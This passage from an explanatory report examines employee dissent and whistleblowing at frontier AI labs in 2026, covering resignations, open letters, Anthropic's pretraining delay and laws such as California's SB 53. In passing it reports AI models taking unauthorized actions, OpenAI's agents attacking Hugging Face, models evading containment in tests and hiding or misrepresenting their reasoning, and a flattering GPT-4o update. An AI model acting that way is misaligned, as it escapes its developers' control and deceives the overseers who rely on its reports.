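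Coxon had a strong claim to sincerity. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left after four months, two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future. He was therefore objecting to the whole enterprise, and the company had no specific launch to cancel in response.

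Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and his admission that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger's statement may have been harder for the company to dismiss than Coxon's, since he was still responsible for much of the relevant work. He also kept his place in later discussions.

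Within days, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development, and OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano was joining its nonprofit's board. TechCrunch, in the article reposted by Ammon News, remarked that Coxon's attempt to draw attention seemed to have worked. But OpenAI announced the appointment only a day after Coxon resigned, and it almost certainly took longer than that to arrange, since Christiano had to withdraw from some government work.

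Four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress and committed the company to admitting outside evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributed his change of mind to AI speeding up its own development and to an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic had also begun to slow down before Coxon left. A week earlier, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reported that around 150 product engineers had moved to security, reliability and privacy work. Coxon may have made the essay more urgent, but its main commitment can be explained without him.

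On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. Eleven days later, the company announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

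News organisations disagreed about whether this was a release delay. Ortutay described a delay in training, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference may not matter much to customers, since a model that starts training six weeks late will probably also reach them late, but it matters for judging dissent because nobody has shown that Coxon or anyone else stopped the release of a finished model.

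The stock market's reaction may help the next objector answer an executive who claims that investors will always punish a delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement. Rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend and may have affected the price.

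### When many people share a doubt

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. It attracted powerful allies partly because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Far fewer employees would have signed a letter opposing a launch planned for the next month.

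Several dissenters are harder to dismiss than one because one person's doubt has many possible explanations, such as an unusual temperament or a misread test. In the earlier example of five reviewers, the chance that a model is dangerous is 1.2% if only one reviewer objects, 14% if two object, and 69% if three object.

These figures assume that the objectors reached their views separately. If two of the three are only repeating what the first told them, the chance of danger is about 6%. Dissenters should therefore ask potential allies what they have seen before sharing their own views. Having more allies also helps because a company can quietly fire or reassign one critic but would struggle to do the same to 50 people who build its models.

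In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models. The sources said researchers had found the models difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and had seen the most advanced ones hide their reasoning or write misleading versions of it. Some staff thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

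The report is good evidence that the doubt is widespread at both companies, but it can't show how widespread. Its two dozen sources were people familiar with the debates, who weren't necessarily employees or opposed to a release, and the two companies employ thousands. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter, and some sources may have been describing the same conversations.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned a delay to pretraining. If this was the delay that Amodei announced six days later, Anthropic had decided on it before the article appeared, so publicity didn't cause the delay, though it may have affected how the company presented it.

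Anthropic's spokesperson also warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a good answer to one proposal employees were debating, to use the strongest models only inside the companies. A dissenter who prevents a public release could leave the company free to use the model for its own AI research, which also worries Christiano. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait.

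### Reporting to the board or a regulator

Going directly to the board can put an employee's job at risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI researcher, sent some directors a memo about what he considered weak protection against theft of the company's secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He said the memo was a major reason, but OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising concerns.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives some employees a safer way to report. It covers those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who tests models' biological capabilities should qualify, but a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not. Contractors generally don't qualify.

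The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the law's other requirements. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

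These numbers are much lower than those in the Preparedness Framework's definition of severe harm, so an employee might have a protected concern about a danger too small to meet that definition. But concerns about the flattering GPT-4o update and ChatGPT's adult mode would probably not have been protected, however strongly staff objected.

A covered employee can report a problem to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or fix it. The company may not punish the employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it. If a dismissed employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

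Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and responses with the company's officers and directors, except those accused in the report concerned. A tester whose objection never got past the Safety Advisory Group could use this channel to reach directors if the concern met the law's definition, but the quarterly update may come long after a launch.

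The other main laws cover more people, though none was written for release decisions:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, some contractors | Suspected lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Suspected lawbreaking, or a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public | Company superiors or a government body |
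| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities; the public in limited cases |

The European rules are unusual in protecting some people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. SB 53 does not list journalists or social media among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected. Because Anthropic is now a listed company, American securities law also protects its employees if they report suspected fraud against investors. This might include telling investors that a model is safer than the company's own tests suggest.

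All these laws protect people who report concerns, but none gives them power over the release. A lab could release a model the day after a tester files a well-founded report about it under SB 53. The Attorney General can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that break SB 53's safety requirements, but releasing a model that an employee considers dangerous is not in itself a violation.

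### Whether whistleblowing works, and what it costs

Most research on whistleblowing concerns fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than either auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries.

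Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. These cases were large scandals, so the figure may overstate the risk for someone who makes a quiet internal report. The study also leaves out frauds that nobody exposed, including any that an employee tried and failed to expose.

Internal reports seem to help companies too. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that American companies whose staff made more use of internal hotlines went on to face fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. But these employees, like the nurses in Edmondson's study, may have spoken up because their companies already listened.

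An AI researcher who warns about an unreleased model has a harder case to make than an accountant who reports false invoices. Fraud has a legal definition and usually leaves documents, while the researcher's warning is mostly a prediction. Investigators may be unable to confirm it before the launch, and if the model then causes no visible harm, people may conclude that the warning was wrong.

After the Challenger disaster, the engineers Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission about their objections to the launch, and their employer, Morton Thiokol, reduced their responsibilities. Colleagues shunned Boisjoly, and he eventually left the company. Members of Congress objected to McDonald's treatment, and Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the booster joint.
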